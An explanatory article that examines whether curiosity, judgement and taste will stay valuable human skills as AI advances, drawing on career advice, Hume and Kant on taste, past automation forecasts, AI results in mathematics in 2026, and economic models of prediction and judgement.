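# Curiosity, judgement and taste as human skills that AI may not replace

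## What is being claimed about curiosity, judgement and taste?

Many employers, economists and technology executives expect curiosity, judgement and taste to hold or gain value as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over routine mental work. This expectation has spread along with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text and can draft reports, write software and answer questions in seconds. The reasoning is that if drafts and answers become easy to produce, the work left for people will be to ask good questions, decide what to do and tell good work from bad. Career advisers therefore recommend cultivating these abilities.

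### Who makes the claim

In March 2026 the American business author Daniel Pink, in *AI Is Getting Smarter. Humans Need These Skills*, an issue of his newsletter, listed six abilities that he said become "more valuable — not less" in the age of AI. The first two are "asking better questions" and "developing good taste". The others are persistence in revising, assembling parts into a meaningful whole, dividing work between people and machines, and integrity. The newsletter announces a video titled *The 6 Skills AI Will Never Replace*, which is a different claim. "When answers get cheap, curiosity becomes priceless," Pink says in the video, as quoted by the newsletter writer sanctuary2024 in *How To Beat the Bots*. He defines taste as "discernment, judgment", the ability to draw on experience, intuition and values to choose one option from many, so judgement and taste are a single entry on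 his list. In an interview, A.Team's *Daniel Pink on How AI Will Change What It Means to Be a Knowledge Worker*, he was more cautious: "AI is good at generation; we're good at taste. For now."

Jobs for the Future, an American workforce-training nonprofit, uses the term "durable skills" for skills that "hold their value across economic shifts and technological change". Its president, Maria Flynn, gives this definition in *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Times Observer. Her examples include conflict resolution, motivating other people and ethical judgement. She adds that AI does not necessarily work well in grey areas and that people are better, "for now", at seeing all the angles of an issue. The organisation had earlier made a firmer claim in *The AI-Ready Workforce Report Finds Most Jobs Will Be Transformed,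 Not Displaced* (Swartsel, 2023), which described durable skills as ones that AI can "augment but not fully replace".

In late 2024 the World Economic Forum, the foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, surveyed more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers in 55 economies for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025). Some 69% of them called analytical thinking a core skill for their workforce, and 67% said the same of resilience, flexibility and agility, according to Euronews (2025). Curiosity and lifelong learning came eighth in the Forum's ranking, at 50%. Neither judgement nor taste appears in the top ten under its own name, though both overlap with analytical thinking (first) and creative thinking (fourth). The ranking shows what employers say they need, not what AI can do. Analytical thinking also came first in the two previous editions, so AI cannot be the whole reason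 for its place.

The World Economic Forum's later publication *New Economy Skills* (2025) disputes the word "durable". It describes human skills as hard to automate but "surprisingly fragile", because recessions and crises can erode them quickly. Flynn means that a skill keeps its value, while the Forum doubts that people keep the skill itself, so both can be right.

Technology executives prefer the word taste. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Have good taste?* (2026) collects their remarks from that February. "Taste is a new core skill," wrote Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that "when anyone can make anything, the big differentiator is what you choose to make". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the word more narrowly when advertising for people to recruit researchers.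 He wanted recruiters with taste and a feel for where the field was heading. Microsoft's *The essential human skills for AI success* instead calls curiosity "our most important advantage as humans".

The executives mean different things by taste. In The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, the developer Shawn Wang treats taste as restraint, because people who can easily build anything will want to build everything, and "most things should not be produced". Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snap, sees taste in product design as anticipating what people want. The investor Will Manidis dislikes the whole discussion because it puts people "at the end of the chain of creation", grading what a machine has already made. In *Why We Like Things*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Celine Nguyen complains that people who invoke taste often don't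 explain what it is.

### What the three words mean

Curiosity is the drive to find things out for their own sake, and it includes choosing which questions to ask. For example, a nurse who notices that patients on her ward fall more often on Sundays might spend an unpaid evening going through the shift records to find out why, without anyone asking her to.

Psychologists have mostly studied the drive. In the 1950s, Daniel Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, which new sights and sounds arouse and which fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, the desire for knowledge, which he thought was mainly human. According to Marvin and Shohamy (2016), he held that curiosity arises when uncertainty or a lack of information makes an animal uncomfortable. George Loewenstein (1994) proposed in *The psychology of curiosity* that people become curious when they perceive a gap between what they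 know and what they want to know, and that they feel this gap as a deprivation. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but brief, why it goes with impulsiveness, and why satisfying it often disappoints. His account also implies that people must already know something about a subject to notice what they are missing. The nurse, for example, is puzzled by the Sunday falls only because she knows how many falls are usual.

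Pink's "asking better questions" is a skill, and it doesn't always accompany the drive to find things out. Many curious people ask poor questions, and a consultant can ask excellent ones for a fee without being curious about the answers.

Judgement is reaching a sound decision when no rule settles it. A surgeon deciding whether to operate on a frail man of 85 has to estimate what is true, such as how likely he is to survive or to walk again. The surgeon also has to decide what matters, including how much a few more years count against months of pain, and who should make that choice. The estimates can be checked, at least over many cases. If a surgeon gives a hundred patients a 90% chance of survival, about ninety should survive. Decisions about what matters can't be checked this way, and two surgeons can agree on every probability and still disagree about the operation without either having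 made a mistake of fact.

The lists rarely keep these two senses apart. When Flynn says that people judge from knowledge and lived experience, she could mean either. Ellison Carter's essay for Harvard's school of public health, *Taste and the End of Scarcity*, is more concerned with deciding what matters. In environmental health, Carter writes, software can now produce dozens of scenarios of people's exposure to a hazard in the time that one used to take, so the researcher's work is to decide which model, with which assumptions, serves which community's needs. Carter calls this ability taste, which shows how much the terms overlap. The distinction matters for comparisons with AI because researchers can score a machine's estimates against outcomes, but to score its view of what matters they first have to decide whose view is right.

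Taste is the ability to tell better from worse where no agreed test exists. For example, an editor may have two opening paragraphs for the same article, both accurate, grammatical and the right length. She sees that one is better, and most of her experienced colleagues agree, though none of them could write down a rule that explains why.

Philosophers have long argued about whether such a verdict can be correct. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling in the observer but argued that some observers judge better than others. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thought good judges of art have this fine perception, along with practice,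 wide comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense, and that their "joint verdict" is the standard of taste. He also allowed that some disagreements involve no error, as when a reader likes Ovid best at twenty and Horace at forty.

In 1790, Immanuel Kant gave a different account of taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*, he thought that someone who calls a thing beautiful judges from a feeling of pleasure, yet claims that everyone else ought to share it. No rule or proof can compel others to agree, but Kant thought the claim was legitimate because it appeals to a "common sense", a shared capacity to judge by feeling that draws on the same mental powers as ordinary knowledge.

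On Hume's account, a machine that reliably predicted the joint verdict of good judges would offer most of what an employer could want from taste. But on Kant's account, a machine without feelings makes no judgement of taste, however good its choices are. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whom Carter also discusses, argued in *Distinction* (1979) that good taste is largely fluency in the preferences of the powerful. If he was right, an employer who pays for taste may partly be paying for a privileged upbringing.

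### Substitutes, complements, tasks and jobs

Economists ask whether a new technology is a substitute for a person's work or a complement to it. A substitute does the task in the person's place, which tends to lower what the task pays. A complement makes the person's work more valuable as the technology gets cheaper or better, as improvements in cars made the ability to drive more valuable. The same tool can do both. A program that drafts advertisements is a substitute for the junior copywriter who used to draft them and a complement to the creative director, who now has forty drafts to choose from instead of three.

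AI usually takes over individual tasks within a job. In ABC News' longer version of the same Associated Press story, Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School gives the example of nursing. He says AI can do a nurse's paperwork, which frees time for care, the part he valued when he was a patient. But a hospital could instead use the saved time to employ fewer nurses. If AI does half the work in a job and the other half needs human skill, an employer with no more work to offer can manage with half the people. Jobs for the Future found durable skills to be at least somewhat important in all 50 large occupations it studied, but Swartsel is too quick to take this as a sign that abrupt displacement is unlikely.

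### Three claims in one piece of advice

Pink's title and description combine two claims that need different evidence. "Never replace" is about what AI can do, and "more valuable" is about what people will pay for. His "for now" adds a third claim, about timing. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

The first claim is that AI cannot do these things. Microsoft's writers say: "Only humans ask, What if we tried something completely different?" AI's present failures are weak support for this claim because they tend not to last. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GAIA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) of questions that are simple for people. At its release in 2023, people scored 92% and the language model GPT-4, with plug-in tools, scored 15%. Later systems have closed much of the gap. Better support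 would be a reason why no amount of training could supply the ability, or scores that stayed flat through several generations of models while scores on other tasks rose. One good blind comparison in which qualified judges found a machine's choices as good as those of skilled people would be enough to refute the claim.

The World Economic Forum's report contains some evidence on this, but it is poor. The Forum and the job site Indeed had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate its own ability to substitute for people in more than 2,800 skills. It rated none "very high" and 69% "low" or "very low". These are self-ratings, and they also reflect whether a skill needs physical presence, which is irrelevant to taste.

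Sceptics think AI can acquire these skills through training. "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it," wrote the chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. Training needs examples or grades, however, and it is unclear what the grade should be when good judges disagree. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen interviewed, replies that language models already contain judgements of taste, because developers train them on literary criticism and on people's ratings of their answers.

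A more modest and more plausible claim is that AI will do these things later than others. Developers can automatically check answers to mathematics problems and train a model on the results, but they can't check an opening paragraph that way. Margondai and colleagues describe models overtaking experts quickly on well-specified tasks with clear answers, which fits this claim. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year. If AI caught up just as fast on taste and on deciding what matters, that would count against the claim. Margondai and colleagues also note that the remaining human advantages have been shrinking. The length of the delay matters to anyone taking the advice, because five years might see a sixty-year-old designer through to retirement but would cover little of an eighteen-year-old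 student's career.

Another claim is that these abilities gain value whatever AI can do. Its supporters make two separate arguments. One is that the abilities are complements to AI. Graham argues that when anyone can make anything, the scarce part is knowing what to make. An IMF article (2025) applies the same idea to curiosity, on the grounds that language models will run short of new information and only people, driven by curiosity, will design the studies and knock on the doors to gather more. Evidence that pay for choosing and questioning rises where AI spreads, and that human choices improve the result, would support this argument. Flat pay, or human choices that made the result worse, would count against it. The argument also depends on AI being worse, or more expensive, at choosing than at producing. If a machine can choose as well and as cheaply as a creative director, it becomes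 a substitute for her, and the argument no longer shows that the abilities gain value whatever AI can do.

The other argument is that people sometimes want a human to do the work. Asked whether he would have let a robot do what his nurse did, Iansiti says no. A preference like that could survive any improvement in AI. The test of how strong it is would be whether customers pay more for the same work when a person does it, and continue to do so once the machine version is familiar.

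Even a lasting human advantage does not guarantee good pay. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, yet cleaning houses remains badly paid because so many people can do it. An ability that AI lacks earns a premium only while it is scarce relative to demand. The premium for taste will therefore shrink as more people successfully follow the advice to cultivate it. That advice also assumes that practice improves taste, as Hume thought, which could be tested by checking whether people who have trained choose better than comparable people who have not.

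## How have earlier lists of skills safe from machines fared?

Economists have published lists like Pink's for more than twenty years, so some can now be checked. The best known included driving, medical diagnosis, creative work, dealing with people and skilled use of the hands. Machines can now do several of these. The forecasters' reasons matter as much as their accuracy, because advice about taste and judgement often relies on the same reasons.

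### Rules that nobody can write down

*The New Division of Labor*, by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2004), begins with a forecast that overestimated computers. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon create mass unemployment. Levy and Murnane thought the committee had wrongly assumed that computers would master every kind of thinking. A computer of the 1960s could play a good game of chess, but even in 2004 nobody had programmed a machine to cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl.

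They concluded that well-paid work would increasingly consist of "expert thinking" (solving problems that have no routine solution) and "complex communication" (persuading, explaining or otherwise conveying a particular interpretation of information). According to the website Farnam Street, they also gave driving on the open road as an example of a skill beyond software. The education columnist Justin Reich (2013) wrote in *Dancing with Robots* that few books had done more than this one to shape his view of what students need to learn.

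The theory behind the list came from a 2003 paper that Levy and Murnane wrote with another economist, David Autor. They argued that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, the ones a person can do by following explicit rules, and complement people in the rest. They took the dividing line from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) gives examples of this unspoken, or tacit, knowledge, such as riding a bicycle, telling a joke and recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. A child learns to ride by trial and error, without the physics of gyroscopes, but a programmer writing conventional software would have had to specify every step and exception. Autor calls this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. In a 2014 paper about it, he wrote that the challenges of replacing people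 in tasks needing adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense".

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne stopped dividing work into routine and non-routine, because machines had begun to learn from data. They asked instead what engineers would still find hard, and named three bottlenecks, which were the dexterity to handle objects in awkward settings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence for work such as negotiating and caring. Their estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk concerned what machines could technically do, not how many jobs would disappear. They thought it was easy to generate something new but hard to state human creative values, in effect taste, clearly enough to program them. They expected creative occupations to be safe for decades.

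A year later Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, recommended "ideation" (coming up with new ideas), recognising broad patterns, and complex communication. They chose these skills after revisiting Levy and Murnane's driving forecast, which was by then clearly failing. Vivek Haldar, who reviewed the book in *You can't run with the machines*, was disappointed that they had not worked out how people could stay employed.

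### Machines that learn from examples

*Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, by the economist Daniel Susskind (2018), lists tasks that were automated after economists had called them hard to automate. The 2003 paper had included driving, legal writing and medical diagnosis among the hard tasks. A type of driverless car appeared two years later, and software for drafting legal documents became common in large firms. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another example, and an app that could do it came out the same year.

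Some of these cases are weaker than others. The cars of 2005 had little autonomy, as Susskind acknowledges, and Waymo did not offer the public driverless rides until 2020. Software that assembles a contract from templates does not argue a case. Complex communication stayed beyond machines for longer. The telephone system Levy and Murnane described in 2004 could work out that a caller's ice-maker was broken but could not take down a street address. Language models now explain and persuade in fluent prose.

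Polanyi's paradox stopped being much of a barrier because programmers no longer had to supply the rule. To teach a computer to recognise skin cancer, they collect photographs of skin labelled with the correct diagnoses. The program uses a large set of numbers to guess the diagnosis for each photograph, and a procedure then changes the numbers slightly to make the next guesses less wrong. After many rounds, the numbers work as a rule that no one wrote and usually no one can read. A Stanford team trained a program this way on about 129,000 images, and it matched dermatologists' accuracy.

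According to Autor, such a machine infers the tacit rules people already follow. Susskind disagrees, arguing that the machine's rules need not resemble human ones. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts had long thought this an awful move, but AlphaGo won the game. A later version learned by playing against itself for three days, without using any human games. Susskind's explanation fits that result better. This matters for the lists because a machine that isn't limited to experts' rules can do better than the experts.

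An editor who knows which opening paragraph is better but can't say why has what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Before machine learning, her inability to explain her choice would have protected her job from software, but it no longer does. It is still hard to grade a machine's work when good judges disagree. That problem doesn't arise in Go, where one player wins, or in diagnosing skin cancer, where a biopsy settles the question. Frey and Osborne's obstacle, the difficulty of specifying creative values, is therefore smaller than they thought but has not gone away. If a machine can learn those values from people's choices, nobody has to write them down, but somebody still has to decide whose choices to use.

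### Creativity and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a hard test of the forecast that creativity would be safe from machines, because finding a proof can take real invention. The result is also easy to judge, since others can check a proof once it has been found.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more, about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified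 version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed ε above zero is enough, because *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

The model started from Erdős's grid, whose points can be read as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős got more equal distances by using more and more prime numbers within that number system. The model kept the primes fixed and moved through ever larger number systems, projecting their points onto the plane. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains that specialists had little reason to try this because, in the most natural generalisation of Erdős's method, the choice of number system makes no visible difference to the result.

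The nine disagreed about how creative this was. Arul Shankar thought the model had shown it could have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believed the same group of experts would have found the counterexample in about the same time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. Thomas Bloom stressed the model's patience in pursuing approaches that people had written off. Even Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Its tools already existed, but using them on this problem was new.

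Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not expect this relief to last, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

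In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that luck explains poorly. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn each point of a space into another point. It holds that if such a map is reversible near every point, it must be reversible as a whole. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Checking the counterexample takes minutes. The map, which is in three dimensions, is reversible near every point, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, so it can't be reversed as a whole.

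The mathematician Terence Tao analysed the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map passes the local test only if about 1,300 coefficients all cancel to zero, which is far more conditions than there are numbers to adjust. Tao called it "highly unlikely" that brute force would find such a map. The geometric explanation came only after the map was found, and one step of it still looked to him like a miracle.

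Larger results followed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to the mathematical survey *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Gowers had been relieved six months earlier that he was not seeing a result of this kind, a proof. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean, and no person has read them all. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

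So the forecast that only people would have new ideas has failed, at least for ideas that others can check. Some of what the forecasters meant by creativity remains untested. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, points out that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI work has come from working through lists of problems people had already posed. Erdős chose his question, and Mathew prompted the one about the Jacobian conjecture. But Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions too.

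### The shrinking sanctuary

Michael Rowe (2025), who works on health professions education at the University of Lincoln, calls making such lists a "sanctuary strategy". People look for abilities that only humans have, AI acquires one of them, and the claim narrows from creativity to a particular kind of creativity. On this view, the lists name whatever machines can't yet do, so they aren't really forecasts. Mathematicians' reactions in 2026 followed this pattern within months. In May they consoled themselves that the result was only a counterexample, and by November that nobody understood the proof.

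Rowe adds that many supposedly human abilities are defined by their effect on others. A nurse who cares deeply but listens badly may leave a patient feeling neglected, while a machine that responds well may not. He proposes asking how AI can help people do more of what they value, and calls the skill this requires "taste". But this does not answer the question of which skills are safe from machines. That question still matters to anyone choosing a career, because a person who uses AI with excellent taste in Rowe's sense may still find that no employer needs her.

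Rowe's objection does not apply to Tao's response to the same events. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he assumes that AI will do a reasonable share of research-level tasks and asks what mathematicians wanted from solved problems. He lists checking a proof, explaining it, getting colleagues to absorb it and working it into the textbooks. He thinks the last is the most valuable and the hardest for AI to optimise. His claim about AI is a forecast, and it may prove wrong like the others.

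Some forecasts held up. Robots still fail at most household tasks, so Frey and Osborne were right about dexterity for at least thirteen years, and Levy and Murnane's apple was a good example. Cleaning still pays badly, partly because computers pushed people out of clerical and factory jobs into hands-on service work, where the extra competition held wages down, as Autor notes.

Expert judgement, by contrast, became more valuable for decades, because computers made information easy to get but people still had to interpret it. In 1979 the average thirty-year-old American man with a bachelor's degree earned 17% more than one with only a high school diploma. By 2004, Levy and Murnane report, the gap was over 50%. Computers were not the only cause, since the supply of graduates also affects their pay. Still, a student who took Levy and Murnane's advice in 2004 probably did well for twenty years,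 even though Levy and Murnane were wrong about driving.

### What a bad record proves

People have wrongly judged skills safe from machines because machines did them badly or because nobody could write down the rules for them. Neither reason is therefore enough to show that AI will never have taste.

The failure of earlier lists is limited evidence that any particular skill on a newer list will be automated. Susskind chose his cases to show where forecasters went wrong, and most of the five failed for the same reason, the arrival of machines that learn from examples, so together they count for less than five failures with separate causes. Forecasters have also erred the other way, as the committee of 1964 did when it expected mass unemployment. This history suggests that people are bad at predicting when machines will take over a skill, and that they err in both directions. Driving took some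 sixteen years to go from a textbook example of human skill to a driverless service.

The record is more encouraging for the claim that judgement will gain value, though most of it comes from a period when computers could supply information but not judgement. Autor himself thinks AI reverses this, because it is good at tacit knowledge and can support decisions that only highly trained people used to make. The forty-year rise in the value of expertise is therefore weak evidence of what happens once machines offer judgements too.

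## Why might judgement become worth more as AI gets cheaper?

Computers raised the value of expert judgement for decades. Since before chatbots arrived, three economists at the University of Toronto, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, have asked whether AI will do the same. In their popular book *Prediction Machines* (2018), they described judgement as becoming more valuable with AI. They are more cautious in their papers, and some of the exceptions they describe there involve abilities that career advisers recommend.

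### Cheap predictions

The three economists start from the idea that machine learning makes prediction cheap. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one lacks, which includes guessing a diagnosis from a scan as well as forecasting the weather. A decision also needs judgement, which means somebody working out how good or bad each outcome would be. They argue that as predictions get cheaper, people base more decisions on them and so need more judgement.

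Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that cheaper AI makes only some kinds of judgement worth more. In their model, a person chooses between a safe option and a risky one. Suppose, for illustration, that a publisher can reprint an old favourite for a sure profit of £10,000, or publish a first novel that will earn £16,000 if readers like it and nothing if they don't. At even odds, the novel is worth £8,000 on average, so she chooses the reprint. Then an editor notices that the plot would suit television, which would add £8,000 if the novel succeeded. The average rises to £12,000, so she publishes the novel. If the editor had instead noticed a passage likely to bring an £8,000 libel claim, the publisher's decision wouldn't have changed, because she was already going to choose the reprint.

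If the publisher has software that reliably forecasts whether readers will like a novel, she publishes when the forecast is good and earns £16,000, with or without the television idea. Now only the libel warning is useful, because the libel risk cuts the novel's profit to £8,000, less than the reprint would earn. Better prediction is therefore a substitute for judgement that spots hidden opportunities and a complement to judgement that spots hidden costs.

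If someone is equally good at spotting opportunities and spotting risks, prediction makes their judgement more valuable only when the risky option could lose more than twice what it could gain, compared with the safe one. A publisher who could lose £10,000 or gain £6,000 is below that threshold, so prediction software makes an all-round editor's judgement worth less to her. The judgement of an editor who is good at spotting promising books loses the most value, and this is the kind of editor most advocates of taste have in mind.

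*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) adds a further condition. In the paper, working out what each possible situation would be worth takes effort, and prediction and judgement are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult".

Machines may also learn judgement. In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that each time a person overrules a machine, the decision becomes data, and that with enough such data prediction can replace judgement. They expected this to be slow where cases are rare (as with presidential elections), where privacy limits data, or where workers sabotage the training of their replacements. Goldfarb still held this view in a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, though he admitted that he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction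 problems. He said that as machines learn one layer of judgement, people "move up the stack" to decisions that machines have not yet learned. At the top of the stack, machines that serve people still need to find out what people want.

Goldfarb's example of someone higher up is a manager at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools. More than twenty people a week now offer him such tools, and he picks one or two, using his knowledge of which colleagues will resist and which of them have the power to do so. One of the hosts, the economist Seth Benzell, thought this sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb replied that AI was a long way from doing it.

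Even if there is always a higher layer of judgement, it need not employ many people, since one manager can choose for a whole organisation. Goldfarb also observed that AI developers build their own judgement into models that everyone else uses, which gives a small number of people extraordinary power. Judgement could become very valuable to them and less valuable to everyone whose decisions the models take over.

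### Spotting the next improvement

Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) uses the phrase for any tool that lets people think more effectively with less effort. It divides a worker's ability into three parts. Implementation is carrying out a task once somebody has decided what to do. Opportunity judgement is noticing that something could be started or improved. Payoff judgement is knowing which action is best once the facts are known.

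The role of opportunity judgement is easiest to see with a designer who improves a product in rounds. In each round she has a chance *g* of spotting something to improve. If she spots something, she makes the change and gains *M*, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort, and goes on to another round. The first time she sees nothing to improve, she stops. Call her expected total gain *V*. With chance *g* she receives *M* and is then back where she started, with *V* still ahead of her, so

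*V* = *g*(*M* + *V*), which gives *V* = *gM*/(1 − *g*).

On average, she makes *g*/(1 − *g*) improvements before running out. That is 1 when *g* is 0.5 and 9 when *g* is 0.9, so a moderately better eye leads to far more improvements.

Software for computer-aided design raises *M*, because at any given effort the drawings come out better or cost her less. If *M* rises from 10 to 15, the total for a designer with *g* = 0.5 rises from 10 to 15, and the total for a colleague with *g* = 0.9 rises from 90 to 135. Both gain 50%, but the colleague gains 45 and the first designer gains 5, so the tool is worth more to the person who is better at spotting improvements. This formalises Graham's remark about choosing what to make.

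The same economists found in 2018 that prediction was a substitute for spotting opportunities, but by "opportunity" they then meant an overlooked reason to take a risk in a single decision. A good forecast makes it unnecessary to spot that reason. In their 2025 work, an opportunity is a chance to do another round of useful work, which a forecast does not supply.

The 2025 result follows almost directly from its assumptions. The tool raises *M*, *M* is multiplied by something that grows with *g*, and, according to a footnote, *g* is the same with and without the tool. The derivation shows that the popular argument is coherent, but only evidence can show whether AI raises *M* and leaves *g* unchanged.

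Agrawal and colleagues also use the model to explain why AI has so far tended to narrow gaps between workers in the same firm. The tool replaces implementation skill, so it helps weak implementers most. With the formulas they choose, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost. As the tool improves, differences in judgement start to matter more and the gap in output widens again, provided that workers initially differed enough in implementation skill. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, use a separate model and find that the gap narrows and then widens in a similar way in many cases. In their model, the outcome depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

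There is little direct evidence for the split between implementation and judgement. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen competitors in a university debating contest. It made the weaker debaters clearer, while the stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. The economists interpret the gains in clarity as better implementation and the other gains as better judgement. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the two skills separately.

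### Knowing what to do with a diagnosis

The case that AI makes payoff judgement more valuable is weaker. The paper's example is a physician who diagnoses a patient and then needs to know a treatment. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 to the patient and the wrong one does harm worth 40. If 70% of the physician's diagnoses are correct, treating a patient is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58 on average. An AI tool that increases accuracy to 80% raises this to 72. A physician who knows a treatment for 90% of conditions gains 12.6 per patient from the tool, while one who knows a treatment for 30% gains only 4.2. In this example the tool and payoff judgement are complements, because a diagnosis is useful only to someone who can act on it.

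However, people who have a good tool also tend to put in less effort. The economists can prove that accuracy still rises despite this in the physician example, but not in their general model. Suppose the physician trusts the tool, hurries the examination, and accuracy falls to 65%. Treating a patient is now worth 51, a loss of 7, but she saves time worth 8, so she is still glad to have the tool. The tool is now worth less to the better judge, because the physician who knows more treatments loses 6.3 on the average patient and ends up 1.7 ahead, while her less knowledgeable colleague loses 2.1 and ends up 5.9 ahead.

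So the value of payoff judgement depends on whether people succeed more often with AI than they did without it. This complicates the career advice, because most people mean payoff judgement when they talk about judgement. The ability that always gains value in the model is noticing what could be started or improved, which is closer to curiosity.

### When the tool has ideas too

The footnote's assumption that the tool doesn't help anyone spot opportunities is hard to defend for language models, because people often ask them for ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or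 evaluate it. The study comes from OpenAI, and it shows who proposed the ideas but doesn't compare their quality. It still shows that *g* does not stay the same for these users.

The formula can be extended to account for this, although the extension is not in the economists' paper. Suppose the AI spots an improvement in each round with chance *q*, and a round yields one improvement worth *M* whether the person, the AI or both spot it. Work then stops only when neither spots anything. If the AI's finds are independent of the person's, the chance of that is (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*), which replaces 1 − *g* in the formula. If the AI and the person notice the same things, whichever notices less adds nothing, and the larger of *g* and *q* replaces *g*.

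| | Worker with *g* = 0.5 | Worker with *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| AI spots nothing | 1*M* | 9*M* |
| AI spots different things (*q* = 0.9) | 19*M* | 99*M* |
| AI spots the same things (*q* = 0.95) | 19*M* | 19*M* |

When the AI's finds are independent of the worker's, AI that has ideas of its own makes the better spotter even more valuable. An AI with *q* = 0.9 would produce 9*M* alone, so the weaker worker adds 10*M* and the stronger one adds 90*M*. When their finds are the same, the gap between the workers disappears. The AI alone would produce 19*M*, so neither worker adds anything.

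Real cases must lie somewhere between, depending on how often the AI finds something when the person is stuck. Model designers can raise *q*, but a person who wants to stay valuable has to notice things the AI misses, and a general reputation for good ideas would not be enough.

The larger numbers in the table may also be too high. They are calculated as if the ninety-ninth improvement were worth as much as the first, which is true of few reports or chairs. If improvements get smaller, extra rounds add less, and the gap between workers narrows even when the improvements the AI finds are independent.

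Agrawal and colleagues consider AI that works without a person, but they assume that its judgement is at best equal to a human's, because somebody has to specify it in advance. This leads to what they call a paradox, in which better tools make full automation less attractive because they make flexible human judgement more productive. Small differences in *g* compound in their formula. A person with *g* = 0.9 makes nine improvements on average, and a machine with *g* = 0.81 makes about four. A machine with *g* = 0.95 would make nineteen, but their assumption rules that case out. If such a machine existed, people might still find work through comparative advantage, but not because their judgement complements the machine's.

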